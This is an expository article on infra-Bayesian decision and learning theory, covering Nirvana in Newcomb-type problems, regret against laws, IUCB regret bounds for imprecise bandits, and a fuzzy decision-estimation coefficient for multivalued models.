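To express the problem with ordinary environments, Diffractor and Vanessa hard-code each policy that Omega might predict into a separate environment. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it enters Nirvana, a state of maximal reward. Murphy picks the environment after seeing the agent's policy. He wants to keep the agent out of Nirvana, so he picks the one with the correct prediction.

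| Agent's policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, no Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box, no Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box, with Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without Nirvana a maximin agent two-boxes, and with Nirvana it one-boxes.

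The construction relies on deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a private coin would contradict every deterministic prediction with positive probability, so if Nirvana is worth infinite reward, tossing the coin would seem infinitely good. Letting Omega predict probabilities would not help, because no single action contradicts the prediction "one-box with probability 1/2".

Nirvana can be worth infinite reward or a reward of 1 at every later step. Infinite reward always deters Murphy, but it makes the mathematics awkward. A reward of 1 a step fits better with learning theory, but may be too weak to deter Murphy. Suppose the agent earns either 0.9 or 0.1 a step until step 1,000, depending on what Omega predicts it will do at that step. A correct prediction would give this agent 0.9 at every step, including those after step 1,000, while a wrong one would give it 0.1 a step until then,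 followed by Nirvana. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 1,000 steps have more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, so Murphy chooses the wrong prediction and the agent gets about 0.10 overall. With γ = 0.99999, those steps have only about 1 per cent of the weight, so a wrong prediction would give the agent about 0.99 and Murphy chooses the correct one.

The trick of adding outcomes with infinite value makes Newcomb's problem a hypothesis like any other, which an agent can hold alongside different hypotheses and learn from experience. Two readers made criticisms that are right about a single round of the problem. One objected that the trick adds these outcomes only so that the agent can ignore them, when one could cross them out instead. The other, a reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, pointed out that the agent seems to behave like an evidential decision theorist who is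 certain that Omega never errs. Worst-case reasoning isn't essential in a single round either, since an agent that assumed the best case would also one-box if contradicting the prediction led to the lowest possible reward.

Appel later wrote that Nirvana had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a natural consequence of the mathematics. The newer formalism in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* ends any branch where an action contradicts the prediction and discards that branch's probability. The result is a contribution, a measure whose total mass may be less than 1. The missing mass is the probability of a contradiction.

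In this formalism the agent minimises loss, and missing mass causes no loss, so it counts as a reward of 1, the maximum. A contribution with total mass λ is therefore an a-measure with offset b = 1 − λ. Beliefs of this kind are the cohomogeneous infradistributions, so Nirvana requires only the offsets already used for updating.

### Which problems it covers

Three more problems show the scope of the construction. In XOR blackmail, the agent's house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay.

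In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Omega puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box when it sees that the box is full.

The table gives each policy's expected payoff and counts a contradiction as the best outcome in the problem.

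| Problem | Policy | Correct prediction | Worst wrong prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay | −$10,990 | $0 | −$10,990 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Transparent Newcomb | One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
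| Transparent Newcomb | Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent refuses the blackmail and pays the mugger, which is the best policy in each problem. An evidential decision theorist would pay the blackmailer, because paying is evidence that there are no termites, and would refuse the mugger. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore doesn't follow evidential decision theory.

The construction fails in transparent Newcomb. An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box should get the million, but Murphy can choose the prediction "always two-box" and leave the box empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as predicted. It never sees a full box, so its actions never contradict the prediction. Both policies in the table guarantee only $1,000, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better one.

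Kosoy and Appel describe the general pattern in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020). A perfect predictor causes no difficulty when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to prevent that situation. For example, Omega might leave the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The agent can then plan to one-box on an empty box. If Omega predicted wrongly, the agent would see an empty box and expose the error by one-boxing. Difficulty arises when the agent has to accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a wrong prediction then keeps the agent from reaching it.

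A condition called pseudocausality separates the two cases. A problem satisfies it if there is an optimal policy π* such that any other policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with π* is also optimal. Transparent Newcomb violates the condition. Always two-boxing leads only to the outcome "empty box, take both", which is consistent with the policy of one-boxing if the box is full and two-boxing if it's empty, but always two-boxing isn't optimal. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* proves that when a repeated problem satisfies pseudocausality, policies that are optimal for the infra-Bayesian hypothesis as γ approaches 1 are also optimal for the original problem in that limit.

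If transparent Newcomb is played repeatedly with a little noise, one-boxing on a full box guarantees more than always two-boxing. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability 0.01 even when it predicts two-boxing. In a single round the two policies still tie, each guaranteeing $11,000. But each time Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing, there is now a 1 per cent chance that the agent sees a full box, one-boxes and creates a contradiction. One-boxing on a full box therefore guarantees an average of about $635,000 a round over 100 rounds and about $964,000 over 1,000 rounds, while always two-boxing still guarantees only $11,000.

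*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also handles the perfect predictor by letting one specify the set of a-measures for each policy directly, without requiring the sets to come from environments. Such a hypothesis is called acausal. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent with acausal hypotheses can match updateless decision theory, which chooses, before any observation, the policy with the highest expected utility. If several policy-dependent environments are possible, the agent chooses the maximin policy over them.

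The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. It covers an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not an Omega that requires one-boxing forever. To recover a set of environments from an acausal hypothesis, Kosoy and Appel allow events with infinitesimal probability. Even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana then deters Murphy from a wrong prediction.

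In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. This is nearly true for agents that already have the right hypothesis. The 2020 theory assumes that agents know their history, so it leaves out the absent-minded driver, a problem in which the agent can't remember whether it has already passed an exit. A larger gap, which Kosoy and Appel point out themselves, is that the analysis gives the agent the correct hypothesis at the start. They find it more interesting to ask whether an agent with a broad prior would learn that hypothesis from repeated play.

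### Regret against a law

Let V(π, Λ) be the lower expectation of discounted reward over the credal set that the law Λ assigns to the policy π. The regret of π on Λ is

R(π, Λ) = (the maximum of V(π′, Λ) over all policies π′) − V(π, Λ).

If Λ allows the true environment, the agent's expected reward is at least V(π, Λ), so it is at most R(π, Λ) below the best possible guarantee.

This is a weaker guarantee than low regret in the true environment. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and a law fixes every other bit at 0 but does not constrain the rest. For γ near 1, the best guaranteed value is about 1/2, and any policy that guesses 0 at the fixed positions attains it. If the real sequence is all zeros, a policy that guesses 1 at the unconstrained positions has no regret on this law but earns only half of what it could. To do better, the agent would need a stronger law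 in its class, such as "every bit is 0".

Given a prior ζ over laws, the infra-regret of π is the average of R(π, Λ) under ζ. A policy is infra-Bayes-optimal if it minimises infra-regret. This is the same as maximising the average of V(π, Λ), because the best guarantee under each law doesn't depend on π. Such a policy exists because the space of policies is compact and V varies continuously.

Learnability means the same for a class of laws as for a class of environments, with R(π, Λ) in place of classical regret.

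### Why optimal policies learn

If a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives each law a positive weight, then every family of infra-Bayes-optimal policies learns the class. The classical proof carries over with laws in place of environments. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies learns it, and that family's infra-regret tends to 0. Infra-Bayes-optimal policies never have more infra-regret than that family, so their infra-regret also tends to 0. Their regret on any one law is at most their infra-regret divided by the law's prior weight, so it tends to 0 as well.

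For example, if the infra-regret is 0.001 and a law has prior weight 1/100, the regret on that law is at most 0.1.

The proof barely uses the worst-case part of the theory, since it needs only the fact that regret lies between 0 and 1. The hard part is showing that a class is learnable. Traps can make a class unlearnable, as they can with ordinary environments.

Finite classes of episodic laws are learnable. In an episodic problem, nothing carries over from one episode to the next, and each law constrains every episode in the same way. The agent can start with the law that guarantees the highest reward per episode and follow the best policy for it. If its average reward falls further below the guarantee than chance would explain, it discards that law and moves to the next. The agent never has to identify the true law. Suppose one law guarantees 0.8 per episode and another guarantees 0.5.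 If only the second is true but the agent keeps earning 0.8, it still does better than the true law guarantees.

The theorem also shows what it would mean to learn Newcomb's problem. If the law for the repeated problem belongs to a learnable class and has positive prior weight, an infra-Bayes-optimal agent's regret on that law tends to 0, so the agent must one-box in almost all rounds, weighted by the discount. The theorem doesn't establish which broad classes containing this law are learnable, and it gives no rate of learning. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", but says the theory may bring better ones closer.

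### Why put probabilities over worst-case hypotheses?

A reader commenting on Gelb's post on credal sets questioned the definition of infra-regret. The definition has three layers: a probability distribution over laws, Knightian uncertainty within each law, and ordinary probabilities within each environment. The reader understood the reason for the inner two but found it strange to treat the choice of law as random and then assume the worst about everything the law leaves open.

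Kosoy answered that average regret and worst-case regret are both standard in reinforcement learning, and that the infra-Bayesian definitions are direct analogues. She also said that nobody has to use the average, and her own papers prove bounds that hold uniformly for every law in a class. Her third answer was that replacing the prior with a credal set of priors gives a more general measure that includes both the average and the worst case. Finally, she argued that if an agent judges policies by their average guarantee, infra-regret is exactly what it loses by not knowing which law is true, so it is a natural measure of how well a policy learns.

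The choice between these measures can change which policy looks best. Suppose policy A has regret 0.02 on one law and 0.20 on a second, while policy B has 0.10 and 0.12. With prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A has the lower infra-regret, at 0.038 against 0.102. B has the lower worst-case regret, at 0.12 against 0.20. If the weight of the second law can be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, B is also better, because the highest average regret is 0.112 for B and 0.128 for A.

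The reader then asked how to justify assigning probabilities to laws when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Kosoy answered that the class probably still contains a law that describes the truth coarsely but usefully. One could start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too hard to compute, then replace each hypothesis with a coarser law that the agent can handle, carrying over the weights. She also offered a more practical reading, in which the prior is a way to demand low regret on most laws while allowing more on complex ones, which take longer to learn. A uniform regret bound is usually impossible without a limit on complexity.

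The practical reading is more convincing. Laws can overlap, since a sequence of zeros satisfies both "every other bit is 0" and "every bit is 0", so the weights can't simply be the probabilities that each law is true. They make more sense as measures of how much performance under each law matters. The weights might come from coarsening a simplicity prior, but that leaves open how to choose the coarser laws.

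Another reader expected the agent to have a credal set over laws and minimise its largest regret. This alternative is workable because regret compares the agent with a separate benchmark for each law. Applying maximin directly to the laws' values would be much worse, because Murphy could then choose the law as well as the environment, making the class equivalent to a single weak law. If the class contained a law that allowed everything, the agent would plan as if it knew nothing and would have no reason to learn a stronger law.

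Pathak suggested using a credal set over ordinary environments instead, with classical regret in each environment. This gives worst-case regret if the set contains every distribution over environments, and Bayesian regret if it contains only one distribution. Kosoy replied that the proposal doesn't address nonrealizability at all, and Pathak agreed.

The sequence in which every other bit is 0 shows the problem. Classical regret compares the agent with someone who knows every bit. For any deterministic policy, some environment makes every guess at the remaining bits wrong, so the policy's regret in that environment is about 1/2 however patient the agent is. No policy learns this class of environments in the classical sense. Leaving out most of the environments could make the class learnable, but it might also leave out the true one. Regret against the law avoids this dilemma because its benchmark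 requires only what the agent can know from the law.

The learnability theorem provides a defence Kosoy didn't mention in the exchange. If a countable class is learnable, every prior with positive weights leads to learning, so the agent doesn't need the right probabilities to succeed in the long run. The weights still affect how soon the guarantee becomes useful. If the class contains traps and isn't learnable, the weights also determine which risks the agent takes, and Kosoy's answers don't settle what the weights should be.

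## Regret bounds for imprecise bandits

By the learnability theorem, infra-Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable countable class of laws, but the theorem gives no rate. In her thesis, Kosoy proves rates for imprecise bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among arms without knowing each arm's credal set.

In every round, the agent pulls an arm x. Murphy picks a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the agent observes an outcome y drawn from that distribution. Murphy's choice may depend on the current arm and on all earlier rounds. The reward r(x, y) is a known function of the arm and the outcome. A hypothesis θ assigns a credal set to each arm, and the agent knows which hypotheses are possible but not which one is true.

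Let r* be the highest lower expectation of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret of a policy over N rounds is

N·r* − (the lowest expected total reward that Murphy can hold the policy to).

If the regret is at most B, the agent's expected total reward is at least N·r* − B, whichever distributions Murphy chooses from the credal sets. When every credal set contains a single distribution, this is the regret of an ordinary stochastic bandit. Zero-sum games with bandit feedback are another special case.

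### Setting traffic lights

Kosoy illustrates the setting with a city that has three roads. Two start in a residential area, one leading to the beach and the other to the cinema, and the third crosses both. Each day the agent sets how long the lights at the two crossings stay red and green, then observes the number of trips on each road. If a light is red for a minutes and green for b minutes, a driver meets a red light with probability a/(a + b) and then waits a/2 minutes on average. The expected wait is therefore a²/(2(a + b)). The reward is minus the total waiting time.

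A hypothesis consists of two numbers, how many trips to expect on the crossing road and how many to expect to the beach and the cinema combined. It leaves open the split between beach and cinema, because the split may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights.

A stochastic bandit doesn't fit because the split changes. The regret bounds for adversarial bandits don't apply either, because the light durations form a continuum and drivers may abruptly switch destination when a duration crosses some threshold. An imprecise bandit allows such jumps, as long as the set of responses open to the drivers depends on the lights in a regular way.

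Suppose the expected number of trips is 0.9 for leisure and 0.15 on the crossing road, in units where each road carries at most 1. Every light must last between one and two minutes. The table gives the total waiting time for two settings.

| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lights last 1 minute | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| As above, but beach drivers get 1.5 minutes of green | 0.285 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

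The first setting has the best worst case of all the allowed settings, so r* is −0.3.

### Regret against the best arm in hindsight

If the residents go to the beach every day however the lights are set, an agent that always uses one-minute lights has no regret under Kosoy's definition, even though the second setting would have saved 0.015 a day. An agent with low regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight would have to make that saving.

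Kosoy's measure therefore gives the weaker guarantee when Murphy's actual behaviour is milder than the worst case and steady enough to exploit. The difference is greatest when the true credal sets contain every distribution. The benchmark r* is then what an agent that knows nothing could guarantee, so a policy can have no regret without learning anything.

The hindsight benchmark isn't always available. In an adversarial bandit, every arm has a reward in each round, even if the agent sees only one of them. In an imprecise bandit, Murphy chooses an outcome only for the arm the agent pulled, so there is no record of what another arm would have earned. Evaluating a different choice against the same past behavior is misleading if the environment would have reacted to that choice. This error occurs in the classical analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which holds a copying opponent's moves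 fixed. Classical stochastic bandits are therefore a special case of imprecise bandits, but classical adversarial bandits are not.

### Four assumptions

With infinitely many arms, a useful bound requires the hypotheses to have some structure. Kosoy represents outcomes as points of a compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space. If there are finitely many outcomes, this set is the set of probability distributions over them, with the outcomes at its corners. She then makes four assumptions.

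1. An arm's credal set contains all distributions whose mean outcome lies in some closed convex set K.
2. K consists of the points of the outcome set that satisfy a system of linear equations.
3. The reward is a convex and 1-Lipschitz function of the outcome.
4. The equations have the form F(x, θ, y) = 0, where F is linear in the outcome y and in the parameter vector θ. Every hypothesis imposes the same number of independent equations on every arm, and these always have a solution in the outcome set.

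Because the credal sets constrain only the mean, the agent can learn from averages. If it pulls the same arm many times, the average outcome must come close to K, even if Murphy changes the distribution after every pull. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for steps that depend on the past, gives the rate of convergence. A hypothesis can still constrain the spread of the reward if the outcome includes powers of the reward, such as its square and cube.

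Because the reward is convex in the outcome, Murphy gains nothing by spreading the outcomes around their mean, so an arm's lower expectation is the minimum reward over K. The Lipschitz condition means that if the average outcome is within ε of K, the average reward is at most ε below that lower expectation. Neither condition restricts how the reward depends on the arm. If a reward function is not convex in the outcome, one can replace it with the largest convex function below it, which has the same lower expectations. The replacement may be steeper, which would worsen the bound.

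The hypotheses are easy to narrow down because F is linear in θ. Once the agent has an average outcome ȳ for arm x, F(x, θ, ȳ) = 0 is a system of linear equations in θ.

### Why inequalities are hard to learn

The second assumption is the most restrictive, since it allows the hypothesis "the mean reward is 0.6" but not "the mean reward is at least 0.6". Kosoy adopted it because it makes an upper bound much easier to derive. In her early attempts, hypotheses that constrained the expected reward only by an inequality often had poor regret bounds.

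In an imprecise bandit, the agent may have to search for a good arm with little feedback. Let the arms be the unit vectors x in a space with D dimensions, and let each hypothesis be a unit vector θ, under which arm x has a mean reward of at least x·θ. Pulling arm θ guarantees a mean reward of 1. But Murphy can make the reward exactly 1/2 for every arm with x·θ below 1/2, and x·θ for the rest. Until the agent tries an arm within 60 degrees of θ, it loses 1/2 in every round and learns only that θ is not within 60 degrees of the arms it has tried. With D = 100, fewer than one arm in three million is that close to θ. If the mean reward were equal to x·θ, as in a linear bandit, the agent could estimate θ from repeated pulls of 100 suitable arms.

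Richer feedback helps because a hypothesis can then leave the reward unspecified while fixing another quantity that the agent can measure. In the traffic example, Murphy can choose how many residents go to the beach, but he can't stop the average total of leisure trips from approaching its true value. The agent can therefore learn that value and use it to work out the worst-case waiting time for every setting.

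If the agent observes only its reward and the outcome is just that number, the outcome set is an interval. A linear equation on an interval either fixes the mean reward, as in a stochastic bandit, or leaves it free. If the outcome also includes the square of the reward, an equation can restrict the mean reward without fixing it. For rewards between −1 and 1, a hypothesis could fix the mean of r² at 0.04. The mean reward could then be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and the agent could learn the value 0.04 by averaging the observed values of r².

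### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB or IUCB, extends the optimism of upper-confidence-bound methods to credal sets. It keeps a confidence set that initially contains every hypothesis. For a given arm and average outcome ȳ, the misfit of a hypothesis θ is the distance from θ to the nearest parameter vector whose equations ȳ satisfies exactly. This vector is chosen from a slightly larger space that also allows constant corrections to the equations. Let D_Z be the dimension of the parameter space, and let η control how much random error the algorithm tolerates.

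1. Pick the hypothesis in the confidence set under which the best arm has the highest lower expectation.
2. Pull that arm, and keep the average of all outcomes since the last time step 1 ran.
3. After τ pulls, find the largest misfit in the confidence set. If it is below 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ, go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise remove every hypothesis whose misfit is above η/√τ, and go back to step 1.

In the traffic example, the most optimistic hypothesis at the start is that nobody drives, so the waiting time is zero. The agent uses a setting that is best under this hypothesis and counts trips. After enough days, the counts clearly contradict the hypothesis, and the agent removes all hypotheses with too little or too much traffic to fit the counts.

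If the average outcome nearly satisfies the equations of the optimistic hypothesis while the agent keeps pulling an arm, the average reward is close to the lower expectation under that hypothesis. With high probability the true hypothesis is still in the confidence set, so this lower expectation is at least r* and the agent loses little. If the average outcome instead violates the equations, the misfit soon reaches the threshold and the agent removes a substantial part of the confidence set.

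The stopping test ensures that some hypothesis has a misfit of at least 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ just before the removal. Afterwards none has more than η/√τ, so the cut narrows the confidence set by a factor of at least 2(D_Z + 1) in one direction. For a convex body in n dimensions, cutting the width by a factor of n + 1 in this way removes at least 1/e² of the volume, or about 13.5 per cent. The extra factor of 2 allows for directions in which the set is already too thin to matter.

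IUCB may require a lot of computation, since it has to maximise over all remaining hypotheses and arms. Kosoy counts only rounds of interaction and does not analyse computing time.

### The main bound

With a suitable η, the regret of IUCB is at most of order

R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C,

up to logarithmic factors. D_W is the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on each arm, and C is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. R and S describe the geometry of the hypotheses. The number of arms doesn't appear, because IUCB only ever pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis. The journal version of the thesis adds a bound of the same kind, with an extra term of order C√N, on the shortfall that actually occurs, which holds with any chosen probability below 1.

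The proof shows where the factors in the bound come from. By the stopping test, a run of τ pulls adds at most about D_Z S⁻¹ η√τ to the regret. The confidence set can lose a fixed share of its volume only a limited number of times before it becomes negligibly thin in some direction. The argument then continues with one dimension fewer, so the number of high-regret runs is of order D_Z². If m runs take N rounds in total, their values of √τ sum to at most √(mN), which contributes the second factor of D_Z. The remaining factors, R and D_W^(5/6), come from η, which must be large enough that random error rarely removes the true hypothesis.

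S can be pictured with a disc as the outcome set. A hypothesis with one equation is then a straight line across the disc, and K is the chord where the line and the disc overlap. Each point on the line outside the disc has a distance from the disc and a distance from the chord. The "sine" of the line is the smallest value that the first distance divided by the second approaches as the point moves along the line, and S is the smallest sine over all arms and hypotheses. If the line passes through the centre, the two distances are always equal and the sine is 1. If it passes at height h above the centre of a disc of radius 1, the sine is √(1 − h²), which is also the ordinary sine of the angle at which the line crosses the circle. At h = 0.99 it is about 0.14, and for a line that only touches the disc it is 0.

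S matters because the misfit measures the average outcome's distance from the line, whereas the reward depends on its distance from the chord. For example, if the line touches the disc only at its highest point, (0, 1), then K is just that point. The outcome (−0.14, 0.99) is only 0.01 from the line but about 0.14 from K. An average outcome can therefore nearly satisfy the equation and still earn much less than the hypothesis allows.

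Many natural credal sets have a large sine. With finitely many outcomes, the sine is 1 if the hypothesis fixes the probability of one event or the conditional probability of one event given another. If the hypothesis fixes the probabilities of k events that can occur in any combination, the sine is at least 1/k. The sine is at least p if some distribution in the credal set gives every outcome a probability of at least p.

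R is the largest size of a parameter vector, in units that depend on how strongly the parameters affect the equations. It converts errors in outcomes into errors in parameters. If an average outcome is at distance ε from satisfying the true equations, the true hypothesis has a misfit of at most Rε. Multiplying a hypothesis's equations by a constant changes R but not the hypothesis, so one can choose the scaling with the smallest R. If each arm has one equation, linked to the parameters by an invertible matrix, some scaling makes R at most the largest condition number of these matrices. The condition number compares how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. If each hypothesis instead fixes the mean outcome completely, as an affine function of θ, R is at most 2.

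In Kosoy's second example, a doctor chooses monthly doses of several drugs for a patient with three possible symptoms. The probabilities of two symptoms depend on five unknown numbers, and the third symptom is unpredictable. The table compares the parameters in three problems, and its last column omits constants and logarithms.

| Problem | D_Z | D_W | R | S | Factor in front of √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
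| Stochastic linear bandit with D features | D | 1 | at most 2 | 1 | 2D² |
| Traffic lights | 3 | 2 | at most 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Three symptoms | 10 | 5 | at most 12 | 1 | 4,600 |

For the stochastic linear bandit, the best achievable order is D√N, so IUCB's bound is too large by a factor of D. If rewards have a range of 1, no policy can lose more than N, so the bound is useful only once it falls below N. This takes about 1,000 days in the traffic light example and about 21 million months in the patient example. For the patient, the theorem therefore shows that learning is possible but gives a doctor no usable guarantee, although IUCB may do far better than its bound.

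The closest earlier result that Kosoy cites, by Tian and colleagues, is more general in that it covers games in which the situation changes from move to move. But its regret bound grows like N^(2/3) and also increases with the number of actions, so it doesn't apply to a continuum of light settings.

### A logarithmic bound when there is a gap

Kosoy also proves that regret grows only logarithmically in N if a suitably defined gap is positive. The classical argument for stochastic bandits doesn't work if the gap is only between lower expectations, because Murphy doesn't have to choose the option that is worst for the agent. He can let a bad arm earn slightly less than r*, so the agent loses a little in every round and takes a long time to notice.

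The argument does work if bad arms are bad even in their best case. Suppose every arm that IUCB might pull either has the lower expectation r* or has an upper expectation at least g below r*. A run of τ pulls of a bad arm then costs about gτ or more. By the stopping test, it also costs at most b√τ, where b is of order R · S⁻¹ · D_Z · D_W^(5/6) up to logarithms. Both can hold only if τ is at most about (b/g)², so the run costs at most about b²/g. With about D_Z² costly runs, total regret is of order

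R² · S⁻² · D_Z⁴ · D_W^(5/3) · (ln N)/g,

up to logarithms of the other parameters. This condition is strong. If the best setting of the lights changes continuously with the hypothesis, there will usually be settings that are worse than the best one by arbitrarily small amounts, and then g is zero.

### What no algorithm can avoid

The lower bounds in Kosoy's thesis show that, in some families of problems, no algorithm has a regret bound that omits R or S and is a product of powers of the other parameters, so R and S are not just by-products of the proof. Two small problems, each with D_Z = 3 and D_W = 1, show why such a bound is impossible.

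For R, let the arms be the points x on a circle of radius 1, and let θ be an unknown point on the same circle. Every pull pays 1 or 0, with probabilities that satisfy

(1 − x·θ) · P(1) = ε · P(0).

Arm θ always gives a reward of 1, and arms far from θ almost never give a reward. If ε is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a pull gives a reward with probability less than 1 in 100,000, averaged over all positions of θ. In 1,000 rounds, any agent therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting no reward, and for some θ its regret is at least 990. R is 10 billion here, because the equation at arm θ depends on the outcome only through the tiny coefficient ε. Each arm has a single distribution, so the difficulty arises even without Murphy.

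For S, place 100,000 arms at equal distances around the circle, and let θ be one of them. There are three outcomes: good, which pays 1, and bad and rare, which pay 0. The hypothesis requires

P(rare) = ε · (c − x·θ) · P(bad),

where c is slightly below 1, chosen so that x·θ exceeds c only at x = θ. At arm θ the right-hand side would be negative if P(bad) were positive, so the outcome must be good. At any other arm, Murphy can make the bad outcome almost certain. The rare outcome then carries the only information about θ, and with ε = 5 × 10⁻⁶ it occurs less than once in 100,000 pulls. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent has at most about a 2 per cent chance of finding the right arm or seeing the rare outcome, so its regret is at least about 980 for some θ. R is only 1 in this problem, but S is tiny because the line for arm θ barely cuts into the outcome set.

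The second problem is another form of the search among inequalities. The agent needs to know whether x·θ is above or below c, and the equation expresses this through a term too small to measure. Requiring equations therefore doesn't rule out hard problems of this kind, but it gives them a small S, so the bound reflects their difficulty.

Kosoy doesn't know whether the factor D_W^(5/6) is necessary, and the exponents in her upper and lower bounds still differ. Her later work with Appel improves the dependence on dimension.

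## Regret bounds for general multivalued models

The bounds in Kosoy's thesis apply only when linear equations define each arm's credal set. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* allows any closed convex set and bounds regret with a new version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner must incur per unit of information.

In each round, the agent picks an action a, observes an outcome o and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1, where the function r is known. A multivalued model M assigns a credal set M(a) of outcome distributions to each action. For example, a household robot's model might give precise probabilities for how objects move but allow many distributions for what people do. As in the classical framework, an action can also be a policy for a whole episode.

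An environment is consistent with M if, after every history, its outcome distribution for each action a belongs to M(a). The environment may use a different member of M(a) in every round, like Murphy in an imprecise bandit. We write f_M(a) for the lower expected reward of a under M. Regret on M over T rounds has the same form as for imprecise bandits, with the highest f_M(a) as the benchmark.

Several models can be true at once, so an algorithm with low regret on every model in its class must come close to the best guarantee that any true model gives.

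### Three changes to the coefficient

Appel and Kosoy start from the constrained coefficient that Foster and colleagues introduced in 2023. For ordinary models it is

min over p, max over M, of E_{a∼p}[max f_M − f_M(a)], subject to E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here p is the learner's distribution over actions, M̄ is its current estimate, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which Appel and Kosoy define as half the sum given earlier. The constraint limits the opponent to models that the learner could hardly distinguish from M̄.

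The first change concerns the distance. Data from a fair coin can never refute the hypothesis that heads has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so the distance from the first belief to the second should be zero. The one-sided distance from a credal set Ψ to a credal set Φ is

D(Ψ → Φ) = the maximum over μ in Ψ of the minimum over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero exactly when Φ contains Ψ. The squared distance in the other direction, from the interval to the fair coin, is about 0.034, because the interval includes a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4.

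The second change replaces f_M(a) in the regret term with f_M̄(a), the reward the learner forecasts. For an ordinary model, f_M(a) is what the agent earns on average if M is true, but for a multivalued model it is only the worst case, and the agent may earn more. The estimator then has to ensure that the forecast reward isn't much higher than the real one.

The third change softens the cutoff at ε². A model just beyond the cutoff doesn't count at all, so the constrained coefficient puts no limit on the regret against it. Foster and colleagues have an algorithm that copes with this for ordinary models, but Appel and Kosoy could not prove a regret guarantee for the excluded models in the multivalued case. Their fuzzy coefficient instead lets the opponent spread a total weight of at most 1 over the models:

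dec_ε(M̄) = min over p, max over weights w, of E_{w,p}[max f_M − f_M̄(a)], subject to E_{w,p}[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

A model at squared distance 4ε² can now have weight 1/4, so its regret term is at most four times the coefficient dec_ε(M̄). In general, the regret term of a model at squared distance d is at most dec_ε(M̄) · max(1, d/ε²).

The soft cutoff also simplifies the theory. The 2021 coefficient subtracts η times the squared distance instead of imposing a constraint. For ordinary models, the constrained coefficient can be strictly smaller than the best bound obtained by varying η. For a compact class of models, however, the fuzzy coefficient equals the smallest value of max(offset coefficient, 0) + ηε² over all η. The offset coefficient here is the 2021 formula with the first two changes.

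### From the coefficient to a regret bound

The algorithm is estimation-to-decisions with the fuzzy coefficient in place of the classical one. It also discards every model whose total expected squared distance from the learner's forecasts M̄ has exceeded a limit β, and chooses p using only the remaining models.

Suppose the true model's total distance stays below β, and set ε² = β/T. The factors max(1, d/ε²) then add up to at most T + β/ε² = 2T over all rounds. Let α bound the total amount by which the forecasts overestimate the expected reward. If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most δ, then

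regret ≤ 2T × (largest dec_ε over all estimates) + α + 2Tδ.

In the classical theory, a small β is enough to make α small. Appel and Kosoy give an example of why this fails for multivalued models. Suppose the true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the environment always gives 0.8, and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is perfectly accurate relative to the model, which allows 0.9. But if a second arm always gives 0.85, the agent keeps choosing the first and loses 0.05 in every round.

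Forecasting the average of past outcomes doesn't prevent this. If an arm gives a reward of 1 in the first half of the T rounds and 0 in the second half, the running average overestimates the reward by a total of about 0.35T.

### A forecaster that imitates a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy's estimator keeps both quantities small by simulating a market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the forecast serves as the market's odds. A pessimistic bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than forecast. Another bettor, included only to prevent division by zero, bets on the uniform distribution.

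Let m be the forecast for the chosen action and μ the member of M(a) closest to it. After outcome o, the bettor for M has its wealth multiplied by

√(μ(o)/m(o)) + D²(m → M(a)).

The estimator chooses m to minimise a wealth-weighted average of the distances 2D²(m → M(a)), plus the pessimist's small term, which grows with the forecast reward. With this choice of m, the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome.

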